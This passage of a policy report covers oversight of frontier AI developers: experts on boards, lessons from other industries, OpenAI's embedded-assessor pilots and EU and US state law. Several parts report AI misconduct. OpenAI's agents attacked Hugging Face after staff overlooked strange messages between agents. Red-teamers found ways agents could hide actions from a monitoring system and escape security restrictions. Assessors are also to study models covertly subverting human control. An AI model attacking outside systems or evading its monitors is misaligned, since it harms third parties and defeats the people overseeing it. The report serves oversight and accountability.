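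The experts' ratings also assume, as Uuk and colleagues acknowledge, that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well, and competent regulators would oversee it. Most of the dispute about board committees is over whether these conditions would hold, so an expert could rate such committees as effective and still expect existing ones to fail.

Only 7.9 percent of the experts, about six people, came from industry, so the results are weak evidence of what the people who would run these structures expect. The survey's first author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index. The team chose the 27 measures partly because earlier experts had recommended them or because they matched accepted practice, so broad approval was likely. Even in a random sample of 76, a result of 70 percent would have a margin of error of about plus or minus ten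 points, so the order of the measures in the table is not very reliable.

Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts in 2023 about good practice at companies trying to build AGI, but collected only ratings. Uuk and colleagues considered this a weakness because ratings couldn't reveal the experts' reasons, so they asked their own participants to explain their answers. Both surveys predate the breaches and halted training runs of 2026, and experts who watched those events may now think better of outside audits or worse of board committees.

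### Checking scores against later incidents

If scorecards measure something real, companies with low scores should have more trouble later. Nobody seems to have tested this systematically. SaferAI lists the link between written commitments and actual practice as a subject for future work.

The Hugging Face breach provides a rough check on OpenAI's ratings. The Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its index about six weeks before the breach and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. SaferAI had given OpenAI's board committee 90 percent. Neither result gave reason to expect that OpenAI's staff would let a suspicious internal evaluation continue. But the index's reviewers had noticed that outside testing of OpenAI's models ended only "after some period of broad internal use", and had urged the company to examine the risks of internal use earlier. That comment came closer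 to identifying the weakness than the ranking did, but it was one of dozens, and it is easy to pick out the relevant one in hindsight.

Earlier incidents can't validate the index, because it already counts them. xAI failed the section on current harms partly because of reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of children. SaferAI's scores are better suited to a test, since they depend only on the text. xAI scored 5 percent for treating risks, the lowest of the 12, which fits its later grade. But SaferAI was assessing safeguards against catastrophes, not image filters.

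There are also too few companies to test whether the scores predict accidents. Suppose two of the five leading developers have a serious accident next year, and they are the two with the lowest scores. Five companies make ten possible pairs, so a scorecard that ranked them at random would pick out that pair one time in ten. Reporting accidents earns a developer credit for openness but also lengthens its accident record, so honest companies could look worse than secretive ones.

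Researchers could test the scores better against small promises than against disasters, because small promises are far more common. For every new model, they could record whether the company published the evaluation report it had promised, on time and with the promised contents. Five companies with ten releases each would give 50 results, though results from the same company wouldn't be independent. If companies with firmer wording kept their promises more often, the scores would at least predict conduct. Grok 4's missing model card, which SaferAI has already identified, would count as a failure.

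## What other industries show about expert boards and independent oversight bodies

There are too few frontier AI developers, and there have been too few accidents, for anyone to show yet that better-qualified overseers make AI companies safer. Other industries have more companies and more accidents to study. Researchers have compared hundreds of bank and hospital boards, while nuclear operators and Boeing have long experience with safety committees. This evidence gives some support for putting more expertise on boards, but it also suggests that the wrong kind of expertise can increase risk.

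### What counts as relevant expertise

Someone who has built large models may never have tested one for dangerous abilities, and a specialist in such tests may never have told a chief executive that a product can't ship. A former bank risk officer has probably done that, but might not notice that a model scored low because the testers gave up too early.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, expect most boards meant to promote ethical conduct at a company to benefit from technical, ethical and legal knowledge. Reviewing how the company manages risk takes a more specific skill, and they think most members would lack it. It also takes more time than a part-time member can give. Senior people find it easier to get information and influence decisions, but junior people often do the actual work.

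The table applies this to the people who oversaw OpenAI and Anthropic in late October 2026. It relies mainly on biographies from OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic, and on The Information's list of OpenAI's directors. A dash means no substantial published work in that field. Some entries are debatable.

| Person | Technical AI | AI safety | Risk in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI directors** | | | |
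| Zico Kolter (Foundation only) | Machine learning professor | Researches the safety and robustness of models | – |
| Paul Christiano (Foundation only) | Helped develop training from human feedback | Founded the Alignment Research Center | – |
| Sam Altman | Runs OpenAI, but not a researcher | – | – |
| Bret Taylor | Co-founded Sierra, an AI company | – | – |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, a software company | – | – |
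| Paul Nakasone | – | – | Cybersecurity, as head of the National Security Agency |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | – | – | Medicine and global health |
| Nicole Seligman | – | – | Law, as Sony's general counsel |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | – | – | Infrastructure and finance |
| David Vélez | – | – | Banking, as founder of Nubank |
| Robin Vince | – | – | Banking, including as Goldman Sachs's chief risk officer |
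| **Anthropic directors** | | | |
| Dario Amodei | AI researcher | Co-wrote an early paper on AI safety problems | – |
| Daniela Amodei | – | Managed safety and policy teams at OpenAI | – |
| Yasmin Razavi | – | – | Venture capital |
| Reed Hastings | Software background, co-founded Netflix | – | – |
| Chris Liddell | – | – | Finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors |
| Vas Narasimhan | – | – | Drug development, as head of Novartis |
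| **Anthropic trustees** | | | |
| Neil Buddy Shah | – | – | Global health |
| Richard Fontaine | – | – | National security |
| Ben Bernanke | – | – | Financial crises, as head of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Uses AI in his research as an astrophysicist | – | Advises the US government on defence and technology |

OpenAI has two independent AI safety specialists on the committee that can halt a release, but neither has a vote on the commercial board. At Anthropic, most of the board's AI safety expertise comes from Dario and Daniela Amodei, the executives whose decisions the other directors are supposed to check.

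Anthropic's prospectus describes its trust as a body of trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Christiano was one of the first trustees, but he left in 2024 to work for the government, and none of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety. thezvi thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". One of its five seats was vacant, so the trust could still add a specialist.

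The trustees have other qualities that matter. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs belonged to one of the teams that found the universe's expansion to be accelerating. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Daniela Amodei praising him for following evidence against "the prevailing wisdom of the field". A trustee like that might ask better questions than a specialist who shares the developers' assumptions, which is roughly what Tallarita wants from "cognitive distance". But good questions are less useful if the trustee can't tell whether the answers are evasive.

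Anthropic credits Narasimhan with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He knows what a demanding safety case looks like, but he learned this in an industry where a company must convince a regulator before it can sell a product.

The specialists pose their own problem because many of them come from the developers. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argues that AI companies have "heavily captured" the AI safety field, and that joining a company's board commits an expert not to speak honestly about it. The claim about board members seems too strong, given how blunt Christiano was about the industry on the day he joined, but his years at OpenAI make the claim about capture harder to dismiss.

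### Banks: knowledge and the job of using it

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 gave researchers a rare chance to see which banks had taken dangerous risks. Two studies of American banks seem at first to have conflicting findings about expertise.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at about 70 of the largest listed banking groups. A group scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. The index also included the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

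Banking groups with a higher index before the crisis had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk during it, where tail risk is the average fall in the share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days. The link with tail risk also held between 1995 and 2010, even after accounting for permanent differences between the groups, so it can't be explained by some banks having a more cautious tradition than others. It could still be explained by a new chief executive making a bank more cautious and strengthening its risk department at the same time.

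Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied independent bank directors with a background in finance. Banks with more of these experts took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis, by both balance-sheet and stock-market measures. They did slightly better than other banks in the good years and much worse in the crisis. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts to approve their plans.

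The most natural explanation is that these directors did what shareholders wanted. Someone who understands complicated financial products can see how profitable those products are, and a bank's shareholders don't bear all the losses if the bank fails. So expertise may have made the directors more confident about taking risks that were good for shareholders on average and bad for everyone else.

These findings are consistent if an expert's assigned job matters as well as their knowledge. The chief risk officer in the first study was paid to limit risk and had enough standing to be heard, while the financial experts in the second had no such assignment. A developer that added three excellent AI researchers to an ordinary board might get bolder decisions, particularly if the researchers were excited about what the next model could do.

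Experts can also bring outside interests to a board. Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Financial Expertise of Directors*, found that companies borrowed more after commercial bankers joined their boards, but that the extra money went to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities. Such lending is good for the lender but not obviously for the company. At an AI developer, a director from a company that sells it chips or buys its models might have a similar conflict of interest.

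### Hospitals: what boards pay attention to

Hospitals are closer to the AI case because their boards oversee safety as well as money, and most board members aren't doctors. Researchers can also measure the results, since hospitals treat enough patients for differences in care to show up.

*Hospital Board and Management Practices Are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance* (Tsai and colleagues, 2015) combined surveys of boards and managers at hospitals in the United States and England with data on quality of care. Hospitals with better-rated boards had better-rated managers, and hospitals with better-rated managers gave better care. Where boards paid more attention to clinical quality, managers monitored it more closely. The surveys covered a single period, so managers may equally have influenced their boards.

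An earlier survey, answered by the chairs of more than 700 American hospital boards, shows how badly a board can misjudge its own organisation. *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (Jha and Epstein, 2010) found that fewer than half of these boards counted quality of care among their top two priorities. Among hospitals whose care was poor by national measures, no chair rated it below the typical hospital's, and 58 percent rated it above. These chairs could have looked up how their hospitals compared, but an AI developer's directors usually can't do the same because there is no agreed measure of how safe one company's models are compared with another's.

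Medical knowledge on a hospital's board seems to improve care modestly. Bai and Krishnan (2015), in *Do Hospitals Without Physicians on the Board Deliver Lower Quality of Care?*, studied nonprofit hospitals in California from 2004 to 2008. Hospitals without a doctor on the board scored about 3 to 5 percentage points lower on three of four measures of whether patients got recommended care. These measures cover routine treatment, so they don't show whether a doctor on the board would help prevent a rare disaster.

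### Nuclear plants and Boeing

American nuclear plants have had something like an expert safety board for decades. Under the traditional rules, a review board independent of the plant's daily operation had to cover fields including nuclear engineering, metallurgy, chemistry and radiation safety. It met at least twice a year once a plant was established, and people responsible for running the plant could be only a minority of those deciding. The board had to have the required expertise as a group, not in each member. That seems a sensible approach for AI too.

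A qualified board can still miss a serious hazard. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining, not designed to hold the pressure, kept the coolant in. The plant had a review board, quality assurance staff and federal inspectors, and the acid deposits had been visible for years. After its own investigation, the operator blamed a management focus on production and a habit of doing the minimum that regulators required.

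Metallurgists understood this kind of corrosion well, so the plant didn't lack knowledge. But when its experts reviewed the plant, its managers had already come to treat the deposits as normal. OpenAI's staff responded similarly to the odd messages between agents before the Hugging Face breach. The American nuclear industry hasn't had another accident like Three Mile Island since 1979, but it changed its training, equipment and regulation as well as its review boards, so this record can't be credited to the boards alone.

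Boeing's board created a committee specifically responsible for aircraft safety only after two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware court let shareholders sue the directors over the earlier lack of such a committee, following the reasoning in the ice cream case *Marchand v Barnhill*. The $237.5 million settlement included a promise to add another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

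By then Boeing had set up an Aerospace Safety Committee and recruited John Richardson, an admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors. Few backgrounds seem better suited to the job. Yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, because the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts. Investigators couldn't find a record of the panel's removal. A month later, an expert review that Congress had ordered described a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other employees over safety culture.

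The committee may still have helped by preventing other failures, and a culture built over 20 years won't change in five. But a committee in Chicago or Virginia can't notice a missing bolt if nobody in the factory has recorded that the panel came off. Board expertise depends on the same reporting chain as every other form of oversight, and at Boeing the first report in that chain was missing.

### Why correlations can mislead

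Companies choose their own directors, which makes all the comparisons above hard to interpret. Suppose 40 companies are careful and 60 are careless. Careful companies have a 5 percent chance of a serious accident and careless ones a 20 percent chance, whoever sits on the board. Thirty of the careful companies appoint safety experts because they care about safety, but only 12 of the careless ones do.

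| | Companies | Expected accidents | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With safety experts | 30 careful, 12 careless | 3.9 | 9% |
| Without them | 10 careful, 48 careless | 10.1 | 17% |

In this example, the experts appear to cut accidents by almost half even though they have no effect. The bias can also make experts look harmful. Boeing added safety experts to its board after two crashes, so a study that compared boards in 2020 might have found experts at the companies with the worst records.

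Researchers sometimes get around this by studying changes that companies didn't choose. *The Value of Independent Directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) found that share prices fell by 0.85 percent on average when independent directors died suddenly. That is decent evidence that investors valued those directors, but the study didn't measure whether they made the public safer, and a board could raise the share price by encouraging the risks that worry AI's critics. A law that required only some developers to add safety specialists to their boards would be more informative, although with so few developers the answer would still be rough.

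### Google, Axon and Meta

Some technology companies have tried creating a separate body to judge their conduct instead of changing the board. Schuett and colleagues describe three such attempts, which had very different results.

| | Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 11 | 22 in 2023 |
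| Planned meetings | Four a year | Two a year, with contact in between | Part-time work throughout the year |
| Power | Advice | Advice | Binding decisions on individual posts, advice on policy |
| What happened | Closed after about a week | Nine members resigned in 2022 | Still operating in 2026 |

Google's council failed over its membership. In 2019 the company appointed two people whom many employees found unacceptable. Staff petitioned to remove them, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly. Google closed the council before it had considered anything. Schuett and colleagues suggest having a special committee choose the first members, because choosing them takes time and expertise. Such a committee might have avoided the controversy, though a company that wants a range of political views on an ethics body will probably upset some people.

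Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras. Its board lasted longer and had at least one success. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition in body cameras, and the company agreed. After a school shooting in 2022, Axon announced plans to put Taser-armed drones in schools. It hadn't consulted the board, which had recently voted against even a limited trial of such drones with police. Nine of the 11 members resigned, and Axon put the project on hold. The resignations and public criticism may have achieved more than the advice had, but a board can resign only once. The board that replaced Axon's original one gives feedback on a limited number of products.

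Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, is the strongest of the three. Meta pays for it through a trust, which funds a separate company that employs the members. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and reportedly earn six-figure sums. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, it was the only AI ethics body they knew of that could bind the company that created it. Even this power is limited, because a company that ignores such a body faces, at worst, legal liability for breach of contract.

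*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the Board's members, gives the best recent figures on compliance. It reports more than 200 decisions, which Meta had to follow, and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. Both members have an interest in the Board's reputation, and "in part" could cover widely varying degrees of adoption. The percentage also counts all recommendations equally, so Meta could accept 225 easy ones, reject the 75 that would lose it money or users, and still reach 75 percent.

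A case from 2023 shows the difference between the two powers. The Board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily. So the Board had power over single posts but little say in Meta's biggest policy change since the Board was created, much as Axon's board had little say over the drones.

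Yoshino and Lemos want AI developers to set up similar bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and a duty to publish reasoned decisions. They judge Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust by this standard and find that it works in "near-total opacity". The criticism is fair, but the comparison is limited because the two bodies do different jobs. The trust chooses directors, who can in principle affect any decision the company makes, while the Oversight Board mostly rules on cases after the event.

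They also want the overseers to apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience. The Oversight Board can apply international human rights law. No comparable standard exists for judging how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. A body that applied the developer's own safety framework would be relying on a document the developer can rewrite.

Schuett and colleagues think an external body is more independent and credible than an internal one, but slower to understand the company. Internal bodies have better access, and DeepMind's internal review committee played a key part in deciding how to release AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But senior management can disband an internal committee at any time. Adding either kind of body may also make other teams check less carefully, because they assume the new body will catch their mistakes.

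### Which findings carry over to AI

The finding about bank risk officers probably applies best to AI developers, because it concerns status and independence more than knowledge of particular products. A developer could copy most of Ellul and Yerramilli's index by appointing a chief risk officer, making that person a senior executive and paying them close to what the chief executive earns. Most of the safety frameworks that SaferAI scored don't mention such an officer, so this would probably be a real change.

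Minton and colleagues' result is harder to apply to someone like Kolter or Christiano. The bank directors were experts in making money from risk, while these two are experts in what can go wrong. OpenAI's safety committee must also consider only the mission, a duty the bank directors did not have. Both differences are reasons to expect more caution from them. A director who knows how to build or sell AI and sits on an ordinary board is a closer match to the bank directors, and both companies have several.

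The hospital findings only partly apply to AI developers. In any industry, managers probably take safety more seriously when their board spends time on it. But hospital boards had fairly good measures of quality, while AI evaluations can miss the ability they are testing for. A misleading score might make even a very attentive board more confident without improving safety.

The biggest difference between AI and these other industries is speed. A metallurgist's knowledge of corrosion stays useful for a whole career, and a nuclear review board could meet twice a year because the plant would be much the same in six months. AI developers release major models so often that a board meeting twice a year would miss some of them. Meta's Oversight Board normally needs eight weeks' notice to meet in person, though it can meet remotely within days. Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. Someone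 who left a laboratory in 2023 has never worked with the kind of agents that attacked Hugging Face, unless they have kept up through other work, as Christiano did by testing models for the government.

This makes it risky to rely on the qualifications directors had when they joined. A company could instead give the safety committee a few full-time technical staff who answer to it and have current access to the models. It could replace these staff as the field changes. The directors would then need enough knowledge to question the staff, which is easier to keep up to date than the ability to do the staff's work.

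The experience of Axon and Meta applies to AI with little adjustment. Each company bypassed the oversight body it had created when it made its most important decision. The body's charter could prevent this by listing the decisions that must come to it first, such as starting a large training run, giving agents access to the internet or weakening the safety framework, and by making any such decision invalid until the body has voted.

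## Outside assessors and the laws that require them

A charter can list the decisions that must come before an oversight body, but someone still has to notice when the company makes one without consulting that body. Assessors embedded in the company might do that. In November 2026, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations, the closest thing so far to a field trial of outside oversight at a frontier developer. The trial is a loose one, because the organisations are studying different questions under different terms. OpenAI also volunteered, so the results will be a poor guide to how a reluctant developer would behave.

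### What makes an assessor independent

An assessor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be agreeable. Working for free removes only part of that reason. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave, is one of the four. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and desks. But OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and the two organisations intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027, so an assessor who wants to be invited back may soften a report without being asked.

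Access to evidence matters as much as money, because a developer that controls the evidence can largely control the finding. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley, chief of staff at the AI safety group Palisade Research. A model might do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down because its developer trained it to pass such tests. Outsiders can detect this only if they see the training data.

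Assessors also need to interview people, preferably including some the company didn't pick. They need the right to publish unwelcome findings and to tell readers when the company has cut something important. Somebody with authority also has to respond to the findings. If an assessor reports a flaw only to the team that caused it, the team may well fix it, but nobody else can check whether it did.

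Developers have fair reasons to resist some of this. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* cites Reuters reporting that developers worry that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. In August, the nonprofit evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

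It therefore helps to ask what each restriction protects. If assessors must read source code on a company laptop that can't leave the building, the code is safer and they can still read it. Compared with the laptop rule, a list of approved interviewees adds much less to the protection a confidentiality agreement would already give, and it damages the assessment far more.

### The September pledges

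Before 2026, outside testing mostly happened shortly before launch. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and several examined GPT-5 for abilities such as deception and hacking. TecnoAndroid reports that people in the field consider this too late, because testers who arrive at the end can't catch bad behaviour as it emerges in training. They also can't watch how a company uses a model internally, and the Hugging Face breach began during internal use.

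On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. thezvi describes the standard as "employee-level access". Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, describe the access Altman promised as ongoing and "employee-like". They asked OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to hold the company to that promise, and worried that their dismissal would become a pretext for giving auditors less access.

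The phrase needs a definition, since even a new engineer at an AI developer presumably can't open every file. In October, METR defined it as ideally giving assessors the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying a similar question, including training code and simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). This standard seems sensible because it ties access to the question being studied and doesn't require the company to open everything.

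OpenAI had by then published its own expectations for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas of work and seven principles, one of which gives it time to fix findings before publication. This delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since nobody can exploit that and the company might use the delay to publish when it would attract less attention.

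### An early trial in the summer

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this from July 21 to August 11, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. CNA reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they used stayed on the premises.

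They found several new vulnerabilities. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system, and another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. A METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year and also found several vulnerabilities. These results are the best evidence so far that outsiders with real access catch things insiders miss, although a company's own security team might have found the same vulnerabilities if it had spent three weeks looking.

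The publication terms were weak. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so outside readers have only the company's word for it.

### The four assessors and their terms

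OpenAI announced the larger programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that examines the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with six staff | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to |
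| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | One training run; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Not announced | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

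Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) shows how detailed these agreements are. It sets out four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

To answer these questions, Apollo will see relevant code, data and training results, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received. It can also question versions of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold material for security, to protect intellectual property or because providing it is technically infeasible, but not because it is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

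Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumor as fact. It also gives OpenAI some control over testimony about its conduct, although each refusal would look bad for the company.

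Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI has the right to request redactions of non-public information. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also get the full, unredacted findings.

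This last term may be the most valuable in any of the agreements. Transluce can't stop a release, but the SSC can, and it would get the findings without management summarising them first. However, the committee isn't wholly neutral toward every assessor. One of its members, Paul Christiano, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. That history might make him more sympathetic to METR's complaints, and OpenAI's managers could reasonably raise it in a dispute.

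Goodfire looks least like an auditor. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that OpenAI has considered buying is an odd choice of outside judge. Goodfire's work may well still make models safer.

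### Does the programme keep Altman's promise?

Critics quickly objected. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow. Von Arx said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list gets in touch, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

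The list of interviewees affects whether assessors learn about a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 of a company's 3,000 employees know about a serious problem, and the company approves 30 people for interviews. If it chose them at random, the assessors would have about an 11 percent chance of meeting at least one of the 12. Choosing the most relevant people would make that much more likely, but a company that wanted to hide the problem would leave all 12 off the list. If employees could approach the assessors in confidence, only one of the 12 would need to come forward.

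Staff messages matter for a similar reason. Staff at OpenAI noticed the agents' strange behaviour weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and people often mention such half-formed worries in a chat but never put them in a report. An assessor who read only finished documents would probably see the official explanation and miss the doubts.

OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and they can use a process to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered some of its researchers' most sensitive tools.

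Both accounts can be true. Access to training data, unreleased models and raw reasoning goes well beyond what outside testers usually get, and a first attempt will have limits. But Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, so OpenAI has not yet kept its September promise.

Some of the critics have reasons to be harsh. OpenAI had just dismissed Tomek Korbak when he called the pledge "an awkward overpromise", as quoted in Head Topics' reprint of the NPR story. It dismissed Mikita Balesni, who helped to found Apollo, at the same time. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But readers don't have to trust these critics on the main facts, because the assessors' own announcements confirm most of the limits.

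The assessments' limited scope is a bigger problem than the assessors' access. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal. The programme therefore mostly studies models, and a model could do well in all four assessments while the company's managers continued to overlook warnings about the next one.

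### How Anthropic's arrangements compare

Anthropic had the idea first, but TecnoAndroid considers OpenAI the first to act on it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published terms for embedded assessors. The nearest comparison is its work with METR, which lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reviews, METR assesses whether Anthropic's written argument about the danger from its models is sound.

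METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and documented the review process in an appendix. A reviewer who starts from the company's own argument can test its reasoning closely but may miss what the company didn't think to discuss. Embedded assessors are supposed to be better at noticing such omissions.

METR has shown that it will publish unfavourable findings. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined what Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded about the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. METR didn't think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

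Anthropic let METR review its next report too, despite the unfavourable verdict. NPR reports that METR's November review, which looked at how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, led some people to call for new regulation. It is less clear whether any of the reviews changed a decision inside Anthropic.

| Test of independence | OpenAI's embedded pilots | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
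| Who selects | OpenAI; it also approves Transluce's individual staff | Anthropic, with its trust approving reviewers since April 2026 |
| Who pays | Transluce takes no fee; terms for the others are less clear | Not clear from the published summaries |
| What assessors see | Selected models, training records and tests | Unredacted risk reports, plus monitoring systems in one three-week exercise |
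| Whom they may interview | Mostly people OpenAI has approved | No general rule published |
| What they may publish | Their own conclusions, after OpenAI's redactions | Critical reviews, with an account of the process |
| Who must respond | The SSC receives Transluce's full findings, but need not publish a reply | No published duty to act on a review |

The two arrangements have different weaknesses, and a developer could combine them. Reviewers would check the company's written argument, while embedded staff would look for anything it left out.

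METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR also stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers of any redacted report need such a statement. Using one assessor for several companies also makes it easier to tell whether differences in the findings come from the companies or the assessors, which OpenAI's four separate agreements don't allow.

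### What European law requires

Developers can end any of these arrangements when they choose. The European Union has gone furthest in imposing legal duties on them. Its AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could start enforcing them on August 2, 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

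Most large developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply, though Meta declined in 2025. Signatories agree to test their most capable models internally and to have qualified outside evaluators test them too, though the developers choose the evaluators. The code makes exceptions when a model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or when a developer has searched early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can do the work.

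The Commission's own powers avoid that weakness. It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's answers aren't enough to judge whether it complies or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU. It can demand access to the model, including source code. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be about $1.5 billion.

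On paper, this passes nearly every test of independence, because a public body chooses the assessor and the developer has to respond. But the powers are very new, and it isn't clear how readily the Commission would use them against an American company. The duties apply to models that developers place on the European market, so they may not cover a model that exists only inside a laboratory, like some of those involved in the Hugging Face attack.

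### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Their report on each new frontier model must also say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum, so a developer could probably comply by reporting hardly any involvement. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

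SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The companies write these reports themselves, and nobody independent has to check them before the state receives them.

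New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. Developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The shorter deadline helps only once a company knows what has happened. In July, for example, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

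Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. An audit tests whether a company did what it promised, which OpenAI's pilots don't do. But by the time of the first audits, developers will have released several more generations of models under rules that let them decide how much outsiders see.

| Measure | When it applies | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
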